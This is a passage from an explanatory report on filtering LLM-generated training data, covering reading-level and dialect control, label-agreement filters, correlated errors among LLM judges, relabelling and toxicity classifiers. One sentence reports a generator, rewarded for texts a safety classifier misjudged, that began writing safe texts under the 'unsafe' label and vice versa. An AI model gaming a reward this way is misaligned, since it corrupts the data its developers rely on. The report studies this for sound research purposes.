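|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 99.3 | 98.3 | 70.9 |
| Answerability | 99.6 | 98.3 | 69.4 |
| Avoiding diagnostic bias | 99.8 | 86.9 | 94.5 |
| Clarity | 85.8 | 73.4 | 70.3 |
| Focus | 92.0 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| Diagnostic relevance | 99.2 | 73.0 | 91.2 |
| All six | 96.0 | 83.8 | 78.6 |

The filter discarded 13.9% of the pairs. Retention was highest when it compared the two rewrites, because they differ more from each other than either does from the original. Clarity had the lowest retention overall.

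The judge had to rank the questions without ties, so even a random order would agree with the intended one half the time. If the judge recognises the difference in a share *g* of the pairs and guesses in the rest, the retention rate is *g* + (1 − *g*)/2. A rate of 70% would mean that *g* is 40%, and that 30 of every 70 retained pairs were ranked correctly only by chance. The real judge was probably better than this, but Li and colleagues did not have people check the pairs, so the number of false acceptances is unknown.

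The judge came from a different company to avoid self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own writing. That doesn't rule out a preference for machine-written text in general. A judge with that preference would easily rank the better rewrite above the original, but would also rank the worse rewrite above the original too often. The figures for medical accuracy and answerability fit this pattern, while those for diagnostic relevance show the reverse. Alternatively, Llama may have been poor at making questions less accurate or less answerable. A developer could find out which explanation is right by having people rank a sample of the pairs.

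### Reading level, personality and dialect

In 2023, GPT-3.5 could already write articles set on the requested continent, but much newer models still miss a requested reading level. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) requested English passages at five reading levels. They measured each passage with the average of four readability formulas, which estimate a US school grade mainly from word and sentence length. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash hit the requested range in 31.6% of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 21.1%. A filter that discarded the misses would remove 68% to 79% of the passages.

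Passages for the two easiest levels were systematically too easy, by about two to three grades, and those for the other levels were too hard. They were about six grades too hard at the middle level, where the target was grades 10 to 12, and about nine to twelve grades too hard at the two highest levels. Zhou and colleagues also built a program that measured an existing passage, had the model replace words or restructure sentences, and accepted an edit only if it moved the score in the right direction and kept enough of the names, numbers and keywords. With this method, 92.5% to 98.8% of passages reached the target, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average.

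They point out that this result is close to circular, because the program edits a passage until it satisfies the same formula that defines success. The study did not test whether people find the passages easier or harder. The check on content was also limited, because an edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would keep the number and pass.

The same caution applies to *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe, 2026), in which GPT-4o wrote Arabic essays at levels of the CEFR, the European scale of language ability from A1 to C2. Control was weak when the prompt gave no level. When the prompt gave the level and listed words typical of it, agreement between the requested level and the level predicted by a readability model reached 0.99. However, the listed words may have influenced the readability model directly, without the essay as a whole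 being at the right level. The readability model also gave reference essays at the top two levels similar average scores, 12.78 for C1 and 12.93 for C2 on a 19-point scale, so a filter based on it could hardly tell those levels apart.

Models also follow instructions about reading level less accurately in long conversations. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025), models tutoring learners at different levels wrote increasingly similar text as the conversations went on.

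*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes three increasingly specific kinds of personality request: expressing a trait such as autonomy, expressing it in a particular tone, and expressing it through particular wording. Some control methods worked reliably for the general trait, but performance often declined as the requests became more specific. Requests for particular wording are the easiest to check with a program, so a request that is easy to check can still be hard for a model to follow.

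Dialect is difficult for both generators and judges. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, found that leading models tended to use standard American grammar even when the prompt requested another dialect. They also asked 17 models to identify the dialect of generated conversations in nine varieties of English. The best models were right only about 70% of the time, and every model scored below 40% on Canadian English. The models often mistook Canadian and Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. A filter has an easier task because it knows which dialect the prompt requested, but a judge that makes these mistakes would still probably reject many good Canadian texts.

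Adding dialect features to a text makes the dialect easier to recognise but can make the text unnatural. Native speakers told Oh and colleagues that texts written from a standard catalogue of dialect grammar were exaggerated and often old-fashioned. For some dialects, the speakers thought a model should avoid up to 90% of the catalogue's features in its own replies. A filter that scores texts higher for having more features would favour these exaggerated texts, which could caricature some groups.

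Training a generator to raise a classifier's score may not strengthen the attribute the classifier is meant to detect. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. For two of their three training methods, most of the reward came from a classifier that estimated the probability *pᵢ* that each dialect feature was present and combined these probabilities as log(1 + Σ*pᵢ*). The method that optimised this reward most aggressively produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers in all three models. People and LLM judges assessed only one of the models, and they found a different method most dialectal. The formula may be part of the reason, since many slightly raised probabilities can add up to as much as a few clear features. A developer who generates many versions of a text and keeps the one with the highest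 attribute score is also optimising the classifier's score, though more mildly, and could check the selected texts with a different tool.

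## How is it checked that a text fits its label?

A message can have the right format, mention the right group and still have the wrong label. For example, a generator asked for a positive message might write "Fatima's team finally sent the report, only two weeks late." If that message were labeled positive in the training data, the new classifier would learn to treat sarcasm as praise.

The usual safeguard is an agreement filter. A classifier reads the text without seeing the requested label and predicts a label of its own. The filter keeps the text only if the two labels match and the classifier's score is high enough. If *y* is the requested label of text *x*, *h*(*x*) the predicted label, *s*(*x*) the score for that prediction and *t* the threshold, the filter keeps *x* when

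*h*(*x*) = *y* and *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

If the threshold *t* is 0.8, for example, a message that the LLM was asked to make positive fails the check when the classifier predicts "positive" with a score of 0.6. Developers often set *t* by hand, but conformal methods can derive it from a labelled sample.

### The LAMBADA procedure

An early and influential version is LAMBADA, which Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019), in *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, designed for developers with only a handful of labelled sentences. It appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020 and works as follows:

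1. Train a classifier on the real examples, such as five per class.
2. Train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the same examples, each written as a label followed by a sentence.
3. Give GPT-2 each label and let it write ten times as many sentences as the dataset needs.
4. Discard every sentence for which the classifier predicts a different label. Rank the others by score and keep the top *N* in each class.
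5. Train the final classifier on the real and the retained sentences together.

Step 4 selects texts by rank instead of by a fixed score threshold, so the lowest accepted score can be 0.99 for an easy class and 0.5 for a difficult one.

With five real examples per class, LAMBADA raised the accuracy of BERT, a small Google language model often used for classification, from 53.3% to 75.7% on flight queries, but only from 60.3% to 64.3% on general questions and from 67.2% to 68.6% on customer-support messages. These experiments don't isolate the filter's effect, because they compare the whole procedure with using no generated data or with other ways of generating it. The requested labels did help, though. When the researchers discarded them and used the classifier's labels instead, accuracy on flight queries fell from 75.7% to 73.2% for BERT, and from 56.5% to 47.2% for an older type of classifier.

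The filter in the flight experiment was weak, since a classifier that is right about 53% of the time will reject many good sentences. This was acceptable because LAMBADA needed only one sentence in ten.

### How many wrong labels remain?

Suppose 15% of the 10,000 workplace messages have the wrong label, and the filter keeps 90% of the correctly labelled messages and 30% of the others. Now suppose the filter is instead an LLM judge that shares the generator's mistakes, so it keeps 70% of the wrongly labelled messages. For example, if the generator labels a sarcastic message as positive, the judge often does too.

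| | Filter with separate mistakes | Judge with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled messages kept, of 8,500 | 7,650 | 7,650 |
| Wrongly labelled messages kept, of 1,500 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Retained set | 8,100 | 8,700 |
| Wrong labels in the retained set | 5.6% | 12.1% |

The judge has the higher retention rate, 87% against 81%, but leaves the worse dataset, and 850 of its 1,300 rejections are mistakes.

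How much a filter reduces errors depends on the ratio between the share of mislabeled messages it keeps and the share of correctly labeled ones it keeps. Before filtering, the odds of a wrong label are 1,500 to 8,500, or 0.176. The filter multiplies these odds by 0.3/0.9, which gives 0.059, while the judge multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, which gives 0.137. A stricter filter that kept 45% of the correctly labeled messages and 15% of the mislabeled ones would leave the same 5.6% of errors as the first filter, with half as much data.

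*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) reports enough data to calculate these rates for a real filter. The generator was instructed to write pairs of customer-service conversations in which one was better than the other, for example friendlier. The label records which one was meant to be better. Two LLM judges then compared the conversations, and either could reject the pair. Human annotators agreed with the label in 73.3% of 150 pairs before filtering and in 84.6% of the 104 pairs that passed.

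These percentages mean that the filter kept 88 of 110 correctly labelled pairs (80%) and 16 of 40 wrongly labelled ones (40%). One judge removed 22 wrongly labelled pairs and 14 correctly labelled ones. The other then removed only two more wrongly labelled pairs, along with eight correctly labelled ones. The numbers are small, but they show that adding a judge doesn't guarantee a cleaner dataset. Both judge models had also generated some of the conversations, which may have made their mistakes more similar to the generator's.

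### Round-trip checks

In question-and-answer data, the answer serves as the label. For a round-trip check, the generator writes a question from a passage and a chosen answer. Another model then answers the question, given only the passage and the question. The filter keeps the pair if the two answers match. The developer has to define what counts as a match, because a strict comparison would reject "in 1998" when the stored answer is "1998". The check also misses errors that both models make, and it tends to remove questions that are hard for the answering model.

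A simpler check is to give an LLM judge the question and answer together and ask for a rating. In *DKL* (2026), a project on teaching models the contents of books, Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the filter kept only pairs rated 10. It removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. For the longer of two books, it kept 1,554 of 2,269 pairs.

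### Distance to real examples

In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler and Ruz (2026) filter generated texts by their distance from real examples instead of by a predicted label. The generator, usually Gemini 3 Flash, saw 10, 25 or 50 real examples of each class and wrote three times as many texts as needed. An embedding model converted each text into a vector of 768 numbers, and texts with similar content tend to have vectors that are close together. The filter kept the texts whose vectors were closest to those of the real examples of the requested class.

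Schindler and Ruz also tried stricter filters with several criteria, but the plain distance worked best. One reason is that a separate limit on cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, adds no information. All the vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between *u* and *v* is 2(1 − cos(*u*, *v*)).

The filtered data raised the average F1 score by 1.75 percentage points over using only the real examples, and by 2.39 points over SMOTE, an older method that creates artificial examples by interpolating between the vectors of real ones. SMOTE was a weak baseline, since it did worse than using only the real examples. The advantage over SMOTE was 4.44 points with ten real examples per class and 0.77 with 50. The filter also beat one based on a teacher model by 0.35 points.

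With 77 classes of banking questions, the method did about a point worse than SMOTE, probably because the classes are too close together for distance to separate them. In a test on finding names of people and places, most of the improvement came from the generated data rather than the filtering. Unfiltered texts raised F1 by 8.40 points and filtered texts by 9.26, a difference that could be due to chance.

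For the workplace messages, distance might be a better check of topic than of sentiment, because praise and a complaint about the same rota share most of their words. With ten real examples per class, though, the method still raised F1 for "anger" in an emotion dataset from 27.8% to 44.6%.

### Edits that should keep or flip the label

Many pipelines create training data by editing existing texts. Some edits should preserve the label, such as replacing "Sikh" with "Polish" in a positive message. Others should flip it, such as changing "Our Sikh colleagues' handover notes saved us a day" to "Our Sikh colleagues' handover notes cost us a day". An agreement filter can check both kinds of edit if the developer sets *y* to the label the edited text should have.

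Another tool is an entailment model, which takes two sentences and estimates the probability that one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) used one in *The Missing Minimal Pair* to check generated variants of stereotypes in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. They needed paraphrases, such as "Women chatter constantly" for "Women talk a lot", and opposites, such as a version ending in "are quiet and reserved".

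A paraphrase needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. The filter removed it if the probability of contradiction was above 0.8 with the two sentences in either order. An opposite needed a probability of contradiction above 0.8 in both orders.

Without the similarity limit, the paraphrase test would accept unrelated sentences, because they rarely contradict the original. The contradiction test is still needed because a sentence and its opposite can use almost the same words. The paraphrase test is fairly lenient, since it accepts a sentence even when the model assigns a 75% probability that it contradicts the original.

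Native speakers accepted 91.2% to 97.5% of the sampled paraphrases, depending on the language, and 93.8% to 97.5% of the opposites. They checked only pairs that had passed the filter, so the number of false rejections is unknown. Stepanova and colleagues chose the cut-offs after inspecting their data, so another project would need to recheck those cut-offs.

An edit can also add the new label without removing the old one. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to check both:

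| Dataset | Old label gone | New label present |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 45% | 98% |
| Requests to a virtual assistant | 71% | 86% |
| Emotional tweets | 58% | 86% |

If every text had exactly one label, the right-hand figure could never be higher than the left-hand one, because a text with the new label would have lost the old one. Where it is higher, either GPT-4o treated some texts as fitting two classes, or the two columns cover different sets of texts. A Yelp review can easily fit two classes, for example by complaining about both the price and the service. A filter that checked only for the new label would keep such a review, which would train the classifier to ignore one of the two complaints.

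### Several judges and shared errors

Judges tend to be wrong about the same texts, which limits how much a panel can improve on a single judge. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the panel is worth roughly

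*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*ρ*, so there is a limit to what more judges can add.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items in the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items in the main dataset, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong.

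Newer and better models still tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared panels of judges on choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same provider.

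Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a set of safety comparisons, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. More independent errors don't guarantee a more accurate panel, so a developer should choose a panel by its accuracy on a labelled sample.

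Agreement can still be useful when the right answer is clear from the text. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked generated product descriptions with 21 judges, made up of seven models with three prompts each. Each description had a label stating whether the text supported a given value, such as "colour: silver". The 21 judges provided only about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. But an expert reviewed 100 labels on which all 21 agreed and found none wrong. When the leading answer had less than half the votes, it was right only 65.1% of the time.

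These results differ from Kohli's mainly because of the task. The colour of a laptop stand is much less open to interpretation than whether one sentence implies another, and sentiment in workplace messages is probably in between. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three model families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, while one family with three prompts reached 89.9%.

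### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge may also rate text from a related generator too highly. But a judge may prefer text from its own model family because that text is better, so *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges rated the same family's responses. All four families tested got more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. No judge rated its own output; the responses from its family came from a model of a different size.

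Familiarity seems to partly explain why the judges preferred text from their own model family. This text was easier for them to predict, and accounting for that reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The models were from 2024, and the reduction doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. The order of the responses had a larger effect. Judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the two responses.

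Other evidence is mixed. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges that rate a model trained on generated data. The average bias score was 8.9% when the judge and the data generator were different models from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro when used alone. That model was also the least stable judge and agreed least with people.

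All of these studies measured preferences between responses, or ratings of them, rather than mistakes about labels. A judge from another model family is still a sensible choice for a label filter because it reduces one possible source of bias. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors are correlated between providers, which suggests that changing the provider won't make the judge's mistakes independent.

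### Losing new and difficult texts

A filter trained on a few real examples recognizes only the kinds of text in those examples. If all five positive workplace messages say "thank you", the filter may give a low score to "Nobody had to work on Diwali this year, and it was Priya who sorted the cover". That message is more useful than another "thank you", because it would show the new classifier a kind of positive message that is missing from the real examples.

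The strictest filter in the tests by Schindler and Ruz required each text to pass a density check and a similarity limit. The texts it kept were near-duplicates of the real examples, and it kept none in six of nine tests on finding names.

Even when a classifier's scores are correct, ranking texts by score fills the dataset with easy examples, because a high score usually means that a text is typical of its class. A fixed threshold may remove very few texts. *BootAug* (2022) reports that most of its altered texts scored at least 0.95, so it tries to remove redundant texts and keep rarer ones with lower scores.

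The best evidence that difficult texts are worth keeping comes from *PromptMix* (2023). Its generator, GPT-3.5, wrote texts near the border between two classes, for example by making a bank customer's question 75% about age limits and 25% about cash machines. GPT-3.5 then read every text again and gave it a new label if another class fitted better. One question requested for "age limit" was "Do I need to be over a certain age to use an ATM?", which became "ATM support". The table shows the accuracy of a small classifier trained on ordinary or borderline texts, with the requested or the revised labels:

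| Dataset | Ordinary, requested | Ordinary, revised | Borderline, requested | Borderline, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking questions | 73.1% | 78.4% | 72.3% | 79.7% |
| Question types | 65.4% | 66.2% | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| Objective or subjective | 85.4% | 87.8% | 77.5% | 89.9% |
| Complaints on Twitter | 64.6% | 71.5% | 61.8% | 75.3% |

Borderline texts produced worse classifiers than ordinary ones on all four datasets when they kept their requested labels, but better ones when GPT-3.5 revised the labels. GPT-3.5 changed the labels of 23% to 42% of the borderline texts, compared with 6% to 22% of the ordinary ones. A filter that kept only the texts whose requested labels GPT-3.5 agreed with would therefore have discarded many of the most useful examples.

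Hard texts are difficult to tell from wrongly labelled ones, because a classifier gives the stored label a low probability in both cases. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) used a rule of thumb based on each text's loss, which is −log *p* if the classifier gives the stored label a probability of *p*. They discarded the 20% of texts with the highest loss as probable errors, and from the rest they selected those with above-average loss as hard but learnable. If 15% of the workplace messages had wrong labels, discarding 20% would remove at least 500 correctly labelled messages, and more if some of the wrongly labelled ones had a low loss.

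The same project shows why difficulty alone is a poor target. When the researchers rewarded a generator for texts that the classifier got wrong, the generator began to write safe texts for the "unsafe" label and vice versa.

Filtering doesn't always make a dataset easier. In tests by Chang, Mao and Qi, annotators rated their confidence from 0 to 2, and the average rose by only 0.02 after filtering. Discarding difficult texts can even help. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) removed texts in the wrong category and many with a high loss, which reduced 200 examples to 68 and improved the trained model's performance by 1.9%. However, these texts came from an optimisation procedure, so they may have contained more strange sentences than texts written from a prompt.

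### Labels that people dispute

Some texts have no single right label. For example, "The new rota is certainly something" could be positive or negative, and readers who know the author may disagree with those who don't. Human annotators often disagree about other judgements too. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons between responses.

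Kohli's test items show such disagreement because 100 people labelled each one. The study treats the majority's label as correct, so if 52 people choose one label and 48 another, a judge that chooses the second is counted as wrong, although its answer is reasonable. On the main dataset, the panel was 22 points less accurate than independent judges would have been, but differences in how much people disagreed accounted for only 6.8% of that gap.

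A filter usually removes disputed texts, since judges are less likely to agree with the requested label or to give it a high score. The new classifier then trains only on clear cases and may be too confident about unclear ones. The developer can instead store the share of votes for each label, such as 60% positive and 40% negative, and train on those shares. The votes should come from people where possible, because judges with similar errors can agree on a text that divides human readers. The developer could also define the labels more precisely, for example by specifying that "negative" means the author reports a problem, whatever the tone.

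### Relabel, down-weight or ask a person

Relabelling keeps the text and replaces its label with the predicted one. It works well only if the new labels are very accurate. The worked example has only two labels, so if the filter rejects messages only because the labels disagree, relabelling the 1,900 rejected messages would correct 1,050 wrong labels but spoil 850 correct ones. Together with the 450 errors that the filter accepted, 1,300 of the 10,000 labels (13%) would be wrong. This is only slightly better than the original 15% and much worse than the 5.6% that remains after discarding the rejected messages. With the judge that shares the generator's mistakes, relabelling would raise the error rate to 19%.

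*Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (2023) tested relabelling under favourable conditions. For most tasks, the new labels came from a classifier trained on a full set of real data, which a developer short of data wouldn't have. Replacing the labels of the most varied texts raised the trained models' accuracy by up to 14.4 points. Removing texts that fitted none of the classes didn't consistently help, possibly because this also removed useful borderline cases.

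In another version the study tested, the better classifier labelled only 90 to 270 texts, and simple models learned from those labels. To avoid unnecessary changes, this version favoured the requested label. Each class's final score was 0.7 times the simple model's score, plus 0.3 if the prompt had requested that class. Another class could therefore replace the requested one only if the simple model scored it at least 0.43 higher.

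Relabelling is risky when the classes are closely related. *PromptAug* (2025), which deals with types of online conflict, describes a text that mixed teasing with criticism. The model relabelled it as sarcasm, a class that the prompt did not mention, so the text blurred the boundary between classes instead of clarifying it.

Down-weighting keeps every text but reduces the influence of doubtful ones on training. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, trained one classifier on 200 to 400 real examples and another on the generated texts. If these classifiers give the requested label probabilities of *P* and *Q*, the weight of the text is *P*/*Q*:

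| Generated text | *P* (real data) | *Q* (generated data) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably has the wrong label | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Typical and correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correct but unusual among the generated texts | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

The probabilities in the table are invented, but they show how the method can give more weight to unusual texts that an agreement filter might remove. Compared with weighting all texts equally, the method raised accuracy from 77.4% to 82.1% on financial sentiment, from 76.9% to 81.9% on irony in tweets and from 72.0% to 75.8% on recognising paraphrases. Accuracy on irony improved even though the classifier trained on real data was only 62.5% accurate on that task.

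Schindler and Ruz compared weighting with a filter that discards texts, which Kuo and colleagues did not do. Weighting was only 0.22 points better, a difference that could be due to chance. Their test was narrower, because they applied the weights to texts that had already passed the distance filter.

Asking a person is the most reliable option if the number of doubtful texts is manageable. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the 11,310 labels on which the generation procedure and the panel's majority agreed, and sent the other 1,416 to experts. Their counts imply that the panel was right in 786 of these cases, the original label in 470 and neither in 160. Discarding all 1,416 texts would have lost the 470 that were correctly labelled, and trusting the panel would have replaced those 470 correct labels with wrong ones. With expert review, estimated label accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.9%. The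 panel's model calls cost $290.50, not counting the experts' time.

Reviewing only the rejected labels can't correct the wrong labels that the filter accepted. Even if reviewers labelled every rejected workplace message correctly, 450 of the 10,000 labels would still be wrong with the first filter, and 1,050 with the judge that shares the generator's mistakes. To detect these errors, someone also has to check a random sample of the accepted messages. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert check 400 accepted labels, and 12 were wrong. The judges had disagreed on all 12.

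## What do toxicity filters catch and miss?

"The Polish contractors are idiots" is a correctly labelled negative message that mentions the requested group, so the format, attribute and label filters would all keep it. A toxicity filter should discard it. For most of the past decade, the standard tool for this was Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data.

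### What a Perspective score measures

A developer sends Perspective a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each requested attribute. The main attribute is toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. Other attributes include severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and sexually explicit content. The identity attack score might suit the workplace messages best, but most research has used only the toxicity score.

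Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Perspective's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the people who rated its training comments could mark a comment as toxic for either reason. Perspective also scores each text without its context, so "You absolute animal" gets the same score whether it is meant as praise for a record sales month or as an insult.

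The score reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, not how severe an insult is or how many readers would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the score on a set of comments, half of which were toxic. Even if 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that set were toxic, only about 5% of the messages with that score would be toxic in a batch where 2% of all messages are toxic.

Readers also differ in what they find toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random online comment toxic.

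Perspective reads only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. A workplace message of 60 words fits, but an insult at the end of a long email has no effect on the score. Scores also differ between languages. In one test that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97. A threshold chosen for English text may therefore be useless in another language.

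### Retraining and closure

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, without version numbers and often without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give a language model the first part of each sentence (the prompt) and test whether the model's continuation is toxic.

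The original scores dated from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the number labelled toxic (scoring above 0.5) had fallen by 49%, though the paper's own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell proportionally more, from 25,000 to 5,228.

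A developer couldn't correct for this by adding a constant to the new scores, because the threat and severe toxicity scores shifted more than the toxicity score, and some models' texts were affected more than others'. Rescoring the same outputs changed the order of models in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for the share of toxic outputs.

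An update can therefore change how strict a fixed threshold is. Suppose the workplace developer generated 5,000 messages before such an update and 5,000 similar ones after it. A threshold of 0.5 would discard more messages from the first batch. If the first batch was about Sikhs and the second about Buddhists, the filter would have been stricter on messages about Sikhs. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a control set of texts whenever a model is added to a benchmark, and a developer could do the same with every batch. A classifier that runs on the developer's own computer avoids the problem, because its weights change only when the developer installs a new version.

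Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that demand for this kind of standalone tool has fallen, and offers no direct help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to check old scores or reproduce a filter that relied on them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers can use them to compare a replacement's scores with Perspective's, but not to score new messages.

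### What developers can use instead

The closest replacement for Perspective is Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions. It measures a similar kind of toxicity and shares some of Perspective's weaknesses. Its documentation warns that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

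Moderation services like OpenAI's and Microsoft's sort text into policy categories such as hate and violence. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that Microsoft's also assigns a severity level. OpenAI's service is free, but developers call it through a name that always points to the latest model, so its scores could change over time, as Perspective's did.

Guard models are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Open ones include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Some accept a new policy with each request. Mistral's Shieldstral answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a message insults a person or a group. FriendliAI, which hosts the model, recommends a separate query for each policy.

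Another option is an LLM judge, such as the one in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which rates toxicity from 1 to 5. For any score of 3 or more, it must also quote the seven consecutive words that best justify the score, so a person can check the decision quickly. Its instructions count bias against protected groups as toxic, along with insults and threats, so it might also reject some stereotypes.

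Many of these tools check for harm rather than rudeness. "Dave is useless and everybody knows it" is toxic by Perspective's definition, but it might not break a policy about hate speech, weapons and crime. Such a policy would prohibit a question about how to engineer a pathogen, however politely it was worded. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* lists toxic content, insults, profanity and derogatory comments about identity as separate categories, so developers can choose which to filter. Developers using a guard model have to check that its policy covers insults.

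### How often the replacements are wrong

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 24 tools on 1,100 harmful and 300 benign prompts. The harmful ones covered 11 categories, including hate speech, self-harm and cyber attacks. This is a selection of the results:

| Tool | Type | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% |
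| gpt-oss-120b | LLM judge | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Moderation service | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | LLM judge | 89.5% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | LLM judge | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% |

Settings and wording matter almost as much as the choice of tool. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as harmful. Counting it as harmless lowered detection from 94.9% to 82.3%. In separate runs, GPT-5.2 was right on 93.9% of the prompts when the instruction just asked whether the text was harmful, but on 86.1% with a longer instruction written like a moderation policy. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longer instruction raised accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5%. A developer therefore has to test the wording on the model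 that will do the filtering.

The low rates for benign prompts may not hold for neutral messages that mention religious or ethnic groups, because Waibl and colleagues chose clearly harmless prompts and left out borderline cases. In the Reddit and Discord tests in *Poly-Guard* (2025), LLM Guard flagged 27% and 32% of the harmless texts. ShieldGemma 2B flagged only 0.1% in both, but it also missed more than four-fifths of the harmful prompts in *BELLS-O*, so it may flag few texts of any kind.

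Error rates also depend on the kind of toxicity. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared LLMs with human moderators on posts from Bluesky. The models were better at recognising harmless posts than at catching rude ones, but better at catching intolerance and threats than at recognising posts without them. If the same holds for workplace messages, an LLM judge would let some insults through and discard some harmless messages as intolerant.

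Older classifiers tend to do worse than newer ones, even on text that should suit them. In tests of offensive language and more specialised kinds of toxicity, *Optimus* (2025) reports an average F1 of 70% for Perspective, 74.5% for OpenAI's service and 90.3% for the best classifiers built on Llama 2 (2023). The tests used the project's own datasets, and a different threshold might have raised Perspective's score.

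Tests on generated text can also overstate how well a filter works. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than any other tool, but a different Mistral model had written 380 of those prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had an unrelated model paraphrase those 380, the filter's score fell to 94%, while the other tools' scores hardly changed. They conclude that the filter had picked up traces of writing by its own model family. A developer who tests a filter on text from a related generator could overestimate how well it would recognise toxicity from other sources.

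### Cut-offs in published pipelines

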